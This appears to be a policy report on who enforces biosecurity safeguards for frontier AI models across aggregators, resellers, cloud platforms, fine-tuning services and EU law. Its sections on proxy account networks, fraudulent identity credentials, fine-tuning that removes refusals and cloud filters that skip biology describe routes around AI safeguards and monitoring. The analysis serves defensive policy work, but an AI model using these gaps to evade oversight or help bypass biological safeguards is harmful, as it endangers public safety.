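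For a model like Fable, an aggregator's filter would add little to the existing classifier. It would be more useful for models with weaker safeguards, and for detecting when someone asks one developer's model a question that another developer's model has refused. Each developer sees only the request to its own model, while the aggregator handles both. At present OpenRouter would probably miss this, because it categorises only a small sample of prompts and stores the results anonymously for most customers.

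### Resellers that hide their customers

Unlike OpenRouter, an unauthorised reseller may have no published address, terms of service or contracts with the companies whose models it sells. It opens accounts with a developer or cloud and sells the access to people who cannot, or would rather not, buy it directly. Such resellers operate even though OpenAI forbids customers to buy, sell or transfer API keys and Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China.

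Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. They bought access through proxy services, which spread traffic over many accounts on Anthropic's own API and on cloud platforms. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

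These cases involved copying Claude's abilities, not biological misuse. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek from the details attached to their requests, and other companies confirmed some of its findings. But it found the campaigns partly because of their volume and repetition, and someone trying to make a biological weapon might need dozens of answers rather than millions. Those few questions would be very hard to notice inside a network that, as Anthropic observed, mixed its customers' traffic together.

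Biological work does pass through such resellers, though, since the customer who drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application reached Claude through a relay account.

Anthropic's response to the February cases included tools that look for coordinated accounts, and stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the categories fraudsters had exploited most. It also began sharing technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI companies. Sharing is particularly useful when a reseller has accounts on several clouds, because each provider sees only part of its activity.

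*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unauthorised resale from the buyer's side. It defines "shadow APIs" as services that sell indirect access to commercial models in restricted regions without disclosing where they get it. OpenRouter falls outside the definition because it discloses its routes. The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same services.

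Researchers found 17 services that had supplied models for 187 research papers. Fifteen were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and only one had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. If one of these services had handled a dangerous request, an investigator might be unable to find a company to question or records to search.

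The researchers also tested whether three of the services sold the models they advertised. They checked eight models on each service, using a technique that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. Of the 24 combinations, 11 (45.83 per cent) failed, and another three gave answers noticeably different from the official model's. The technique was correct 96 per cent of the time on endpoints whose models the researchers already knew, so error alone is unlikely to explain so many failures. But the results come from three popular services and may not hold for the other 14.

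Substituting another model for the one advertised has mixed effects on biological risk. At two of the services, the model sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, which is much smaller and would presumably help an attacker less. But a substitute also lacks the original developer's safeguards. When Zhang and colleagues sent the services harmful requests of many kinds, the answers were sometimes more harmful than the official model's and sometimes less. A developer cannot assume that its refusals, classifiers or records cover a service just because the service uses its model's name.

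The table compares what the company running the model learns about the end user on each route.

| Route | What the company running the model receives | Smallest target it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Application on OpenAI's API, with safety identifiers | A stable code for each user | One user |
| Application on OpenAI's API, without them | The application's account | The whole organisation |
| Application through OpenRouter, with user codes | A hashed identity for each user, if the provider requires one | One user, if the provider acts on it |
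| Application through OpenRouter, without user codes | One identity for the whole account | The application's OpenRouter account |
| Application through Vercel to a model that a cloud runs | A code for each user, for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | The cloud's customer; unclear whether one user |
| Unauthorised reseller | The reseller's own accounts | One of those accounts, and everyone using it |

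### Who can vet a biologist?

Unlike an attacker, a virologist with a good reason to use a model's full abilities wants the company running the model to know who she is. If she works for a large institute that buys directly from OpenAI, she has several ways to identify herself. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets organisations apply for wider use of its mainstream models in biology by describing themselves and their intended uses. A separate programme for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialist life sciences model, is open to organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements and limited to approved users.

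OpenAI lets approved organisations build GPT-Rosalind into their own research applications and internal tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a further programme that gives the model to trusted developers of biosecurity software, such as tools for detecting outbreaks early. In both cases OpenAI vets the organisation that builds the application.

Vetting is much harder when a software company sells an AI laboratory assistant to 300 universities and biotechnology firms. OpenAI could approve the software company, but that would not show that every scientist using the product was legitimate. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's trusted access for a managed workspace covers approved internal users and cannot be extended to customers or third parties. If OpenAI took the same approach in biology, each of the 300 institutions would need its own approval.

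The software company could vet the institutions itself, since it has a contract with each and may know their staff by name. But it earns more when it approves more customers, and it may have no one who understands biosecurity. A cloud platform knows who pays the bill, but that could be a university's central computing department. The institution can best confirm that a scientist works there and that her project has passed a safety review. It can also be wrong, and, as with reviewing flags, its managers may be directing the misuse.

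It would make sense for the developer, the institution and the application to divide the work. The developer could judge which institutions and types of research qualify, since it knows what the model can do. The institution could vouch for the scientist, and the application could attach proof of the approval to her requests. A safety identifier cannot serve as that proof by itself, because it only shows that two requests came from the same user. OpenAI's cyber programme has part of what is needed. It ties each approval to a particular person or service, project, model and product, so that one approval does not extend to everything else an organisation runs.

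On a cloud, the company running the model also has to recognise the approval. Anthropic seems to have solved this for whole organisations, because it sells Mythos to vetted customers through Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as directly. Vetted cloud customers can therefore get different treatment, but this doesn't establish whether a scientist using one of their products can too.

OpenAI's position on clouds is less clear. Its GPT-Rosalind programme for Enterprise and Business customers requires an agreement with OpenAI, so a laboratory that buys its AI only through Azure or Bedrock would apparently have to add OpenAI as a second supplier. For the mainstream models, AWS or Microsoft would have to apply OpenAI's looser settings to the right customers on their own systems. A biologist at a small company may find it easier to open an account with the developer than to get every company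 in the chain to recognise her approval.

### Are identity checks worth it?

Anthropic has begun asking some Claude users for a government-issued identity document. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, a company called Persona carries out the checks, which can begin when someone uses certain capabilities or as part of routine safety measures. The Information reports that some customers must also supply a phone or webcam photo of themselves. Neither source describes a rule specific to biology.

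An identity check makes it harder for a banned person to return and gives the police a name if serious misuse occurs, but it identifies only the account holder. If Anthropic checks the founder of a company that makes an AI laboratory assistant, it still knows nothing about the people who use the assistant. Only the application maker could check them, and most application makers have no obvious reason to pay for checks and lose the customers who object.

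Some people also evade identity checks. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a trade that includes account farms, sellers of phone numbers for passing sign-up checks, and brokers who create false credentials. Identity checks should still deter an impulsive amateur and slow down a reseller that needs thousands of accounts, but they would be less effective against a well-funded group that needs only one account.

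The checks can also push honest people towards sellers that don't verify their customers. The shadow API users whom Zhang and colleagues identified had written research papers, and most were at institutions in places such as China where developers restrict access. Zhang and colleagues also cite high prices and payment barriers as reasons for using these services. Each such customer makes the services more profitable and makes any malicious customer harder to detect among the legitimate traffic. One founder in Beijing who lost access to Claude Code around the time of Anthropic's new rule told The Information that he had switched to OpenAI's competing product, although OpenAI also bans customers in China. He did not know whether the rule was the reason he lost access.

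The cost of identity checks matters most for small purchases. A hypothetical $2 document check would equal 40 per cent of OpenRouter's smallest purchase but a negligible share of its largest. Students, hobbyists and people without a suitable document would be the most likely to give up, and very few of them have any interest in pathogens.

Privacy is a serious objection because people ask AI models about their health, their legal problems and their unpublished research. A list connecting those questions to passports would attract thieves and governments. Hashed email addresses are safer but not anonymous, since anyone with a list of addresses could hash each one the same way and look for matches. An application can avoid this by giving each user a random code and keeping the record of which code belongs to which user private.

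A reasonable compromise would be to give every user a code and check the identity of only a few. A code costs almost nothing, reveals little and is enough to block a persistent user, so there is a good case for requiring codes in any application that offers a model with strong biological abilities. Developers could ask for identity documents only from people who want looser biology safeguards, who have more to gain from proving who they are, and from accounts that behave like resellers. However, developers and clouds would still rely on the application to issue the codes honestly, and OpenAI's guidance does not describe a way to check this.

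## Who answers for a fine-tuned model or a hosted open-weight model

A customer who changes a model can undo some of the work its developer did to make it safe. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model. The definition includes changes that can make a model more capable without altering its weights, such as connecting it to a web browser or writing a program that lets it act as an agent. Fine-tuning does alter the weights, so it can weaken a model's trained refusals, sometimes without the customer intending it.

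When fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, preventing misuse depends more on safeguards outside the weights. For example, the maker of an AI laboratory assistant might fine-tune a model on its own protocols and end up with a copy that answers questions about pathogens that the original refused. A real-time classifier could still block those answers, and monitoring could still detect a user who keeps asking, but only if the company running the copy applies both.

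### Who holds the changed copy

Customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service upload training examples, and OpenAI trains and runs the fine-tuned model. OpenAI can therefore test the model, watch how people use it and switch it off.

When a model is fine-tuned on a cloud platform, the cloud provider holds those powers. On Azure, Microsoft trains and hosts custom versions of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI receives none of the training data, prompts or answers. OpenAI trained the original model to refuse harmful requests but cannot check whether the custom version still does.

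A customer that downloads an open-weight model and changes it on its own computers has sole control over the model's safeguards. If the customer removes the model's refusals, no other company would be able to tell.

The copies also last for different lengths of time. OpenAI's fine-tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires the base model, and it has set 23 October 2026 as the last day for those based on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. Microsoft supports some fine-tuned models after the base model has been retired. A copy on a customer's own computers can last as long as someone keeps the file.

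### What customers can fine-tune in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* notice. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a custom model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027. The notice gives no reason for the closure.

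The models customers could fine-tune were already old. In May, a customer wrote in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini were available. GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini have been gone since October, so presumably only the larger GPT-4.1 models remain.

Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a method in which a grader scores the model's answers and the training rewards high scores. In June 2026, any Azure customer could use this method on o4-mini, and invited customers could use it on GPT-5. Microsoft also kept fine-tuning open for current customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) on the company's blog.

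GPT-5 matters most on that list because OpenAI treated its reasoning model as "High" capability in biology from its release. The invitation is itself a safeguard, since Microsoft decides who can change the model. But Microsoft has not published its criteria for choosing customers, so it is unclear whether they include a biosecurity check.

AWS sells Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, according to its *Models at a glance*. But the Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* is Claude 3 Haiku, a far weaker model from 2024. This fits Anthropic's promise to do a new safety assessment before offering fine-tuning of its heavily protected models. The other closed models on the fine-tuning list are Amazon's own, mostly from its Nova family.

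Customers have much more choice among open-weight models:

- **Bedrock** offers reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, according to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.
- **Amazon SageMaker AI**, a separate AWS service for training models, added 12 open-weight models in March 2026. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b, several Qwen models and several smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.
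- **Microsoft Foundry** offers Qwen3 32B, gpt-oss-20B, Llama 3.3 70B and Ministral 3B, according to Microsoft.

A customer who wants to fine-tune a model therefore usually has to use an older closed model or an open-weight one. This lowers the risk that someone will use these services to fine-tune a model as capable in biology as Fable. It also means that much of the fine-tuning happens on models whose developers have no part in running them.

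### Checks before and after the training

Azure has the best-documented checks on custom models. Microsoft screens the training data first. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a fine-tuning job that failed because a file contained violent material. Ayala's organisation needed the violent examples to train a classifier. It already had permission to loosen Azure's content filters, but that permission did not cover training data. A biosecurity company training a model to recognise dangerous questions about pathogens could have the same problem if Microsoft screened for biology.

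Microsoft then tests the finished copy. If the copy produces harmful content too often, Microsoft blocks its deployment, tells the customer which categories it failed and does not charge for the training, according to the Azure OpenAI documentation. Microsoft logs only whether the copy passed, so it would have no detailed scores to review if a copy that barely passed later turned out to be dangerous.

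After deployment, Azure's real-time filters check the copy's prompts and answers as they do the original model's, and Microsoft's abuse monitoring continues. For customers with permission to avoid storage and human review, software may still examine prompts and answers as they pass through, and Microsoft can restrict a customer if it finds severe or repeated abuse.

These checks would probably catch a copy that had become abusive or sexually explicit, but they are less likely to catch one that had lost some of its refusals on biology. Microsoft's categories for its default safety policies include hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but not biological weapons. A detailed answer about growing a pathogen can read like an ordinary laboratory manual, so a custom GPT-5 could give such answers and still pass a test for violent content. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's biology monitor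 runs on Azure at all. If it doesn't, Microsoft's general filters and abuse monitoring are the only other safeguards on a custom copy with weakened refusals.

OpenAI also tests fine-tuned models on its own platform, though not always consistently. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed with the same training data that had passed before. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. It is unclear whether the biology monitor OpenAI built for GPT-5 also covers fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, although a gap there would be less worrying because GPT-4.1 is a weaker model.

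AWS's abuse rules for Bedrock do not mention custom models. AWS decides which traffic to keep based on the model's name, and it does not explain whether a fine-tuned copy inherits the original's rule. The fine-tuning clause in Anthropic's service terms permits the training and classifies the training data as the customer's own content, but it does not require anyone to test the copy or keep its refusals intact.

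| Where the copy runs | Models open to fine-tuning in 2026 | Checks before use | Checks during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's platform | GPT-4.1 models, for existing customers | OpenAI tests the copy | Unclear for biology |
| Azure, OpenAI's models | o4-mini; GPT-5 by invitation; GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers | Microsoft screens the data and tests the copy | Microsoft's general filters and abuse monitoring |
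| Bedrock | Amazon's models, Claude 3 Haiku, gpt-oss-20B, Qwen3 32B | Unclear | General abuse detection; no stated rule for custom copies |
| Customer's own computers | Any open-weight model | Up to the customer | Up to the customer |

### The European Commission's one-third rule

EU law puts most duties for a general-purpose AI model on its "provider", normally the company that develops it and puts it on the European market under its own name. The law does not specify when somebody who changes the model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as the provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses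 more than a third of the original model's training compute, the number of calculations that went into training it.

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each parameter (or weight) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × 100 billion × 50 trillion = 3 × 10²⁵ operations.
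- The one-third line: 10²⁵ operations.
- A fine-tune on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens: 6 × 100 billion × 10 million = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The threshold is about 1.7 million times larger than the fine-tune. The customer would have to train the model on almost 17 trillion tokens to cross it.

Many customers won't know how much compute the developer used. If they can't estimate it either, the European Commission (2025) provides fixed thresholds to use instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for models with systemic risk, the class that covers the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models. The hypothetical fine-tune uses less than 1/5,000 of the compute at the lower threshold.

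Spending a lot of money might not change the result. If a company spends $1 million renting chips at $2 an hour each, it gets 500,000 chip-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, that is about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the one-third threshold for the invented model.

The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models alike, since training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. It reasoned that a modifier who uses that much compute has probably changed the model in ways the original developer could not foresee. That reasoning is sensible if the concern is a company that turns a modest model into a much more powerful one.

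Compute is a poor measure of how a modification affects biological safeguards, because fine-tuning on a small set of examples can change how a model responds to dangerous requests while leaving nearly everything else about it the same. Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability. Williams and colleagues cite research on ways to improve a finished model, most of which raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

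The guidelines leave the Commission some room to deal with this, because the one-third threshold is only "indicative" and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could argue that a company became a provider by stripping the biological refusals from a highly capable model, even if the company used very little compute. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the threshold as decisive and tells companies that most fine-tuning will fall below it. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

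It can also be unclear who the modifier is. In a footnote on fine-tuning through an API, the Commission suggests that control of the model's weights may be an important factor. When OpenAI trains a custom model on its own servers, that factor points towards OpenAI, which is already the provider. On Azure, the customer chooses the training data, Microsoft holds the copy of the model and OpenAI made the original. The Commission would have to decide such a case on its facts.

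The Commission expected few modifications to cross the threshold in 2025. It said the rule was mainly meant to prepare for a time when companies use more compute to modify models, and that its approach might change.

### Should modifiers have duties of their own?

Williams and colleagues considered a compute threshold four months before the Commission published its guidelines. They thought compute would be fairly easy to measure, but warned that any particular threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, that companies could stop just below it, and that it would miss small fine-tunes that remove safeguards.

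They see a good case for regulating modifiers directly. If the law requires a developer to train its model to refuse questions about weapons, a modifier could undo that training without breaking any rule. A developer could even set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it was forbidden to do itself. Direct duties would let a regulator act against the modifier instead of relying on the developer to do so. Well-meaning companies would also know what to check, and with even a simple registration requirement, regulators would know who was changing powerful models.

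But a great many people and organisations modify models, and few of them are dangerous. Hugging Face, a site where people share models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 when Williams and colleagues were writing, many of them altered versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows customers to modify models, grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Rules for all modifiers would be expensive to enforce, and a start-up might give up on a useful product because it couldn't afford to comply. Some modifiers would also be unable to comply. A customer who fine-tunes through an API cannot examine the weights and may not know that fine-tuning has changed which requests the model refuses.

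A regulator could instead make the original developer responsible. The developer might have to test how modifications could make its model more dangerous, check who its customers are, search their training data for weapons-related material and withdraw access if it found any. The data searches would be hard to apply in biology, because no clear boundary separates data about biological weapons from ordinary biological data. A vaccine company's files, for example, would contain a lot of information about viruses. Developers might respond to these duties by forbidding modifications altogether. Most of the duties would also be impractical for open-weight models.

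Alternatively, victims could sue someone who carelessly modified a model. Relying on lawsuits would avoid a large new system of rules, but victims can sue only after the harm has occurred, and they would have to prove that the modification caused it. These are serious drawbacks if the harm is an epidemic.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and with duties on developers to consider how customers might change their models. They also recommend that regulators watch for harm from modified models and be ready to add duties for a small group of modifiers. Those duties would apply only if the original model was regulated, and only if the modifier had knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had another reason to think the risk had become unacceptable. These modifiers would have to register and show that the modified model was still safe enough, or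 that new safeguards had dealt with the risk.

This suits biology better than the one-third rule because it depends on what happened to the safeguards, not on how much computing the change required. It would clearly apply to a company that sold a powerful model after deliberately removing its refusals. A terrorist would not register, and a company that weakened the refusals by accident would not be covered, because it did not do so knowingly. Accidents are better caught if the platform that trained the copy tests the finished version, provided the test covers biology.

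The proposal's weakest part, when applied to biology, is that it waits for evidence of harm. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of modified models causing concrete harm, which supports caution about regulating thousands of ordinary companies. But the first clear case involving a pathogen could be a catastrophe. A more suitable approach, which they also describe, is the EU's system for certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives. Suppliers must verify that each buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. Microsoft could apply similar rules to its invitations to fine-tune GPT-5.

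The Commission gave more weight to the burden on business. In its FAQ, it defends the high threshold as a way to let "the vast majority of developers" build on existing models without excessive regulation. That is reasonable for a company that adapts a model to answer tax questions, but it does not address the much smaller number of companies that change how a highly capable model responds to questions about pathogens.

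### Open-weight models on someone else's servers

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI gave more weight than usual to how much the model would add to what people could already get elsewhere, because the company would have no meaningful way to intervene after release.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology, then tested it. It did worse than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level, on most of the company's own tests. The two models performed about equally well in outside tests with SecureBio. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

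If anything, the comparison overstated gpt-oss's relative capability, because the researchers did not try to improve the other open-weight models in the same way. But the conclusion depended on which models were available in the summer of 2025 and does not carry over to stronger ones released since. Judging each release against the best open-weight model already available can also miss gradual increases, because ten releases that each add a little could together add a lot without any one of them looking dangerous.

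OpenAI had also tried to build a more lasting safeguard into gpt-oss by filtering hazardous biological material out of its training data and cutting some other biology data by about half. The cut had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. That leaves the companies hosting the model as the main source of protection when people use it online.

Despite this, AWS monitors gpt-oss less than OpenAI's closed models. It exempts gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and two GPT OSS Safeguard models from its rule of keeping flagged traffic, so it has no record of flagged traffic to search if someone repeatedly asks gpt-oss about making a virus more dangerous.

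AWS does not explain the exemption. It may reflect what each developer asks for, since OpenAI can set conditions on who sells its closed models, but anyone can host gpt-oss. AWS may also see little point in monitoring a model that an attacker can download and run privately. That reasoning works for skilled attackers, but novices are more likely to use whatever service is easiest, and biological safeguards exist largely to stop novices. A better justification is that gpt-oss is not capable enough in biology to be worth monitoring. OpenAI's study supports that claim, but it would not justify exempting every open-weight model.

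AWS does not appear to make that distinction. It lists the models whose traffic it stores to detect abuse, and the list includes OpenAI's closed models and Anthropic's Fable, but not Qwen or any other Chinese model. AWS still checks images on Bedrock for child sexual abuse material whichever model the customer uses, so it imposes some rules whether or not a developer asks.

The safeguards Microsoft provides depend on how the customer uses the model. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes three arrangements for models in its older Foundry portal. In the first, Microsoft runs the model and screens prompts and answers for harmful content if content filtering is switched on. In the second, Microsoft puts the weights on dedicated machines that the customer manages. In the third, the customer downloads the model, if that is allowed, and takes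 responsibility for where it runs and how it handles data. Only the first arrangement includes a filter run by Microsoft, and the document doesn't mention biology among the things that filter checks.

In May 2026 Microsoft added DeepSeek V4, a recent Chinese model, to Foundry's catalogue. If Microsoft sells it on the same terms as OpenAI's models, Azure's usual filtering and abuse monitoring apply. If it is an ordinary catalogue model, filtering may be off. Either way, Microsoft does not send customers' prompts to DeepSeek, so DeepSeek cannot check them for dangerous requests.

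European rules do not clearly make the host responsible either. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider. The guidelines' examples do not cover a cloud that runs a model its developer has already published. The guidelines allow an open-source licence to restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety, so a developer could forbid work on biological weapons and its model would still count as open-source. But the restriction would have no practical effect unless somebody checked what people were asking the model.

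A customer can also fine-tune an open-weight model and host the new copy on a cloud. Suppose a company trains Qwen3 32B on Bedrock with its own biology data, and the copy becomes more likely to answer questions about toxins. Alibaba would not know that the copy existed. The company would almost certainly fall far below the Commission's one-third threshold, and AWS has no published rule for retaining the copy's traffic. Of the three, only AWS would both run the servers and see the customer from outside, but it has not promised to check the copy for biological risk.

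## Which party the law and official guidance hold responsible

The main laws on frontier AI in the EU, California and New York put most of their duties on the company that trained the model. Under these laws, a cloud provider that only sells another company's model appears to have no duty to block, record or report a dangerous biology request, even when it runs the model and holds the only copy of the conversation. US government guidance recommends that cloud providers do more, but it is voluntary.

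General criminal and negligence law still applies to cloud providers, but it doesn't specify which company must run a classifier or review suspicious traffic before harm occurs.

### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges for the model. The provider is normally the developer, but it can also be a company that has a model developed for it and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time as part of a business. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a cloud computing service as one way of doing this, along with APIs and downloads.

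Anthropic is therefore the provider of Fable 5, and would be even if European customers could get the model only through Bedrock. AWS runs the model there but neither developed it nor commissioned Anthropic to develop it, so AWS seems to fall outside the definition. The guidelines don't include this case as an example, but under their rule a developer remains the provider when it uploads a model to someone else's repository, which supports the same conclusion. However, a repository only stores a file for people to download, while AWS could block an answer before it reaches the user. The Commission doesn't explain whether that difference matters, and it warns that every case needs its own assessment.

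A reseller that puts its own brand on another company's model, as Microsoft does when it sells OpenAI's models under the name Azure OpenAI, meets only part of the definition of a provider. The reseller must also have developed the model or had it developed. If a cloud paid a laboratory to train a biology model and sold it under the cloud's own name, the cloud would clearly be the provider.

A company that builds someone else's model into its own AI system is a downstream provider. For example, the maker of an AI laboratory assistant that runs on Claude is responsible for the assistant, while Anthropic remains responsible for the model. The maker's duties depend on what its product does. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), companies that provide or use certain AI systems have had to meet new transparency requirements since 2 August 2026. These requirements would do little to stop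 a scientist from asking the assistant how to make a virus spread more easily.

API aggregators such as OpenRouter are harder to classify. OpenRouter didn't develop the models it offers, and if it only passes requests along, it may not have built an AI system around them either. It would then be neither the model's provider nor a downstream provider.

The strictest duties apply to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It must also test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and reduce the risks from its development, sale and use. It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft, and report serious incidents to the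 Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Publishing the weights under an open-source licence doesn't exempt a provider from these duties.

On Bedrock, Anthropic needs AWS's help to meet several of its duties under EU law. Anthropic has to protect the infrastructure that holds Fable's weights, but its staff cannot enter AWS's servers. It also has to report incidents that AWS's reviewers may discover first. Anthropic could therefore face penalties under EU law for failing to do something that only AWS could do, and it would have to rely on its contract with AWS to prevent that.

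The European Commission's FAQ says the Act requires model providers to give downstream providers documentation on a model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policies and how to integrate it safely. The maker of the laboratory assistant can therefore expect this documentation from Anthropic, but the FAQ doesn't describe any duty on the maker to tell Anthropic when a user appears to be misusing the model.

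### When a developer stays out of the EU

A developer that sells only outside Europe can still fall under the Act. Suppose a US developer licenses a model to a software company in Boston, which builds it into a laboratory assistant and sells the assistant to a university in Belgium. Under the guidelines, the model enters the EU market when the assistant does, and the US developer becomes the model's provider even though it has never dealt with a European customer.

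The developer can prevent this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion has to cover distribution and use of the model in the EU, including use in products meant for the European market. If the Boston company sells the assistant in Belgium anyway, that company becomes the provider of the model.

This is the clearest case in which EU rules transfer a developer's duties to an application maker. If the model has systemic risk, the Boston company must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. But the company may have only API access, in which case it couldn't retrain the model to refuse questions about pathogens or secure someone else's servers. The sensible response would be to stop selling the assistant in Europe. The rule gives companies a good reason not to bring an excluded model into the EU, but it is a poor way to get biological safeguards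 running once a company has done so.

The guidelines also don't cover an aggregator that ignores the developer's exclusion of the EU and offers the bare model to Belgian customers through an API. The rule transfers the duties to a company that integrates the model into an AI system, but this aggregator neither developed the model nor clearly built a system with it. Because the developer has opted out, on a literal reading the model may have no provider until a customer builds it into a product. That customer might then take on all the developer's duties without knowing that the developer had excluded the EU.

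It is also unclear how much a developer must do to exclude the EU. A sentence in a licence could be clear and unequivocal without affecting who uses the model. Blocking customers in the EU would be more effective, but a developer that sells through several intermediaries may not know where the customers are.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out more specific measures that a provider can adopt to show that it complies with the Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

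Developers that sign the Code recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees, downstream modifiers and downstream providers, which may include agreeing to share information about risks. Of these terms, "licensee" probably best describes a cloud such as AWS, which runs Anthropic's model with Anthropic's permission. But the statement appears in the recitals, the introduction that explains how to interpret the commitments. It doesn't require a developer to sign an agreement with each cloud, and it cannot require a cloud to agree to one.

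The commitments themselves are stricter about safeguards. A developer's safeguards must suit the way it releases and distributes the model, and must withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and harmful fine-tuning. This should prevent a developer from testing its biological classifier only on its own website and assuming it works elsewhere. The developer must also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it sells the model. If it is not, the developer must take measures such as restricting the model's licence or withdrawing it from sale.

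Samwald and colleagues give developers more freedom over monitoring after release. A developer must monitor the model within its own products, as Anthropic would have to do for its Claude application. The monitoring measure has no matching requirement for products that other companies build. The developer must still gather information about the model's effects, but it can choose among methods such as user feedback, incident forms, privacy-preserving analysis of prompts and answers, and reports of people breaking the usage rules.

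Anthropic could meet part of this commitment on Bedrock by asking AWS to report how many Fable customers it suspends and why. AWS would have to agree, but its terms already allow it to share that kind of information as long as it leaves out the customer's content.

A developer that signs the Code must also send the AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market. The report must describe the versions on sale, any differences in their safeguards, and the developer's assumptions about how others will integrate the model. If Bedrock used an older biological classifier than Anthropic's own service, Anthropic might have to explain the difference, depending on whether the same model with a different classifier counts as a separate version. The reports are confidential, so the AI Office may already know who can change the classifiers on each cloud, even though customers and independent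 researchers don't.

Incident reporting is difficult when several companies each hold part of the evidence. In the recitals, Samwald and colleagues warn that the relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten before the developer learns of an incident. They conclude that developers need to start tracking it before anything goes wrong. AWS stores ordinary Fable traffic for no more than 30 days. If a person asked Fable about a pathogen in the spring and released it in the autumn, investigators might find only the requests that AWS had flagged and kept.

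The Code also encourages developers to find methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly limiting useful biomedical work. Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable's classifier is a good example of such a method, though the Code may not have prompted it.

### What the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026

The duties for providers began to apply in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to fix problems. It can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

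The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so this deadline presumably applies to it. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it has no such grace period, whichever cloud sells it.

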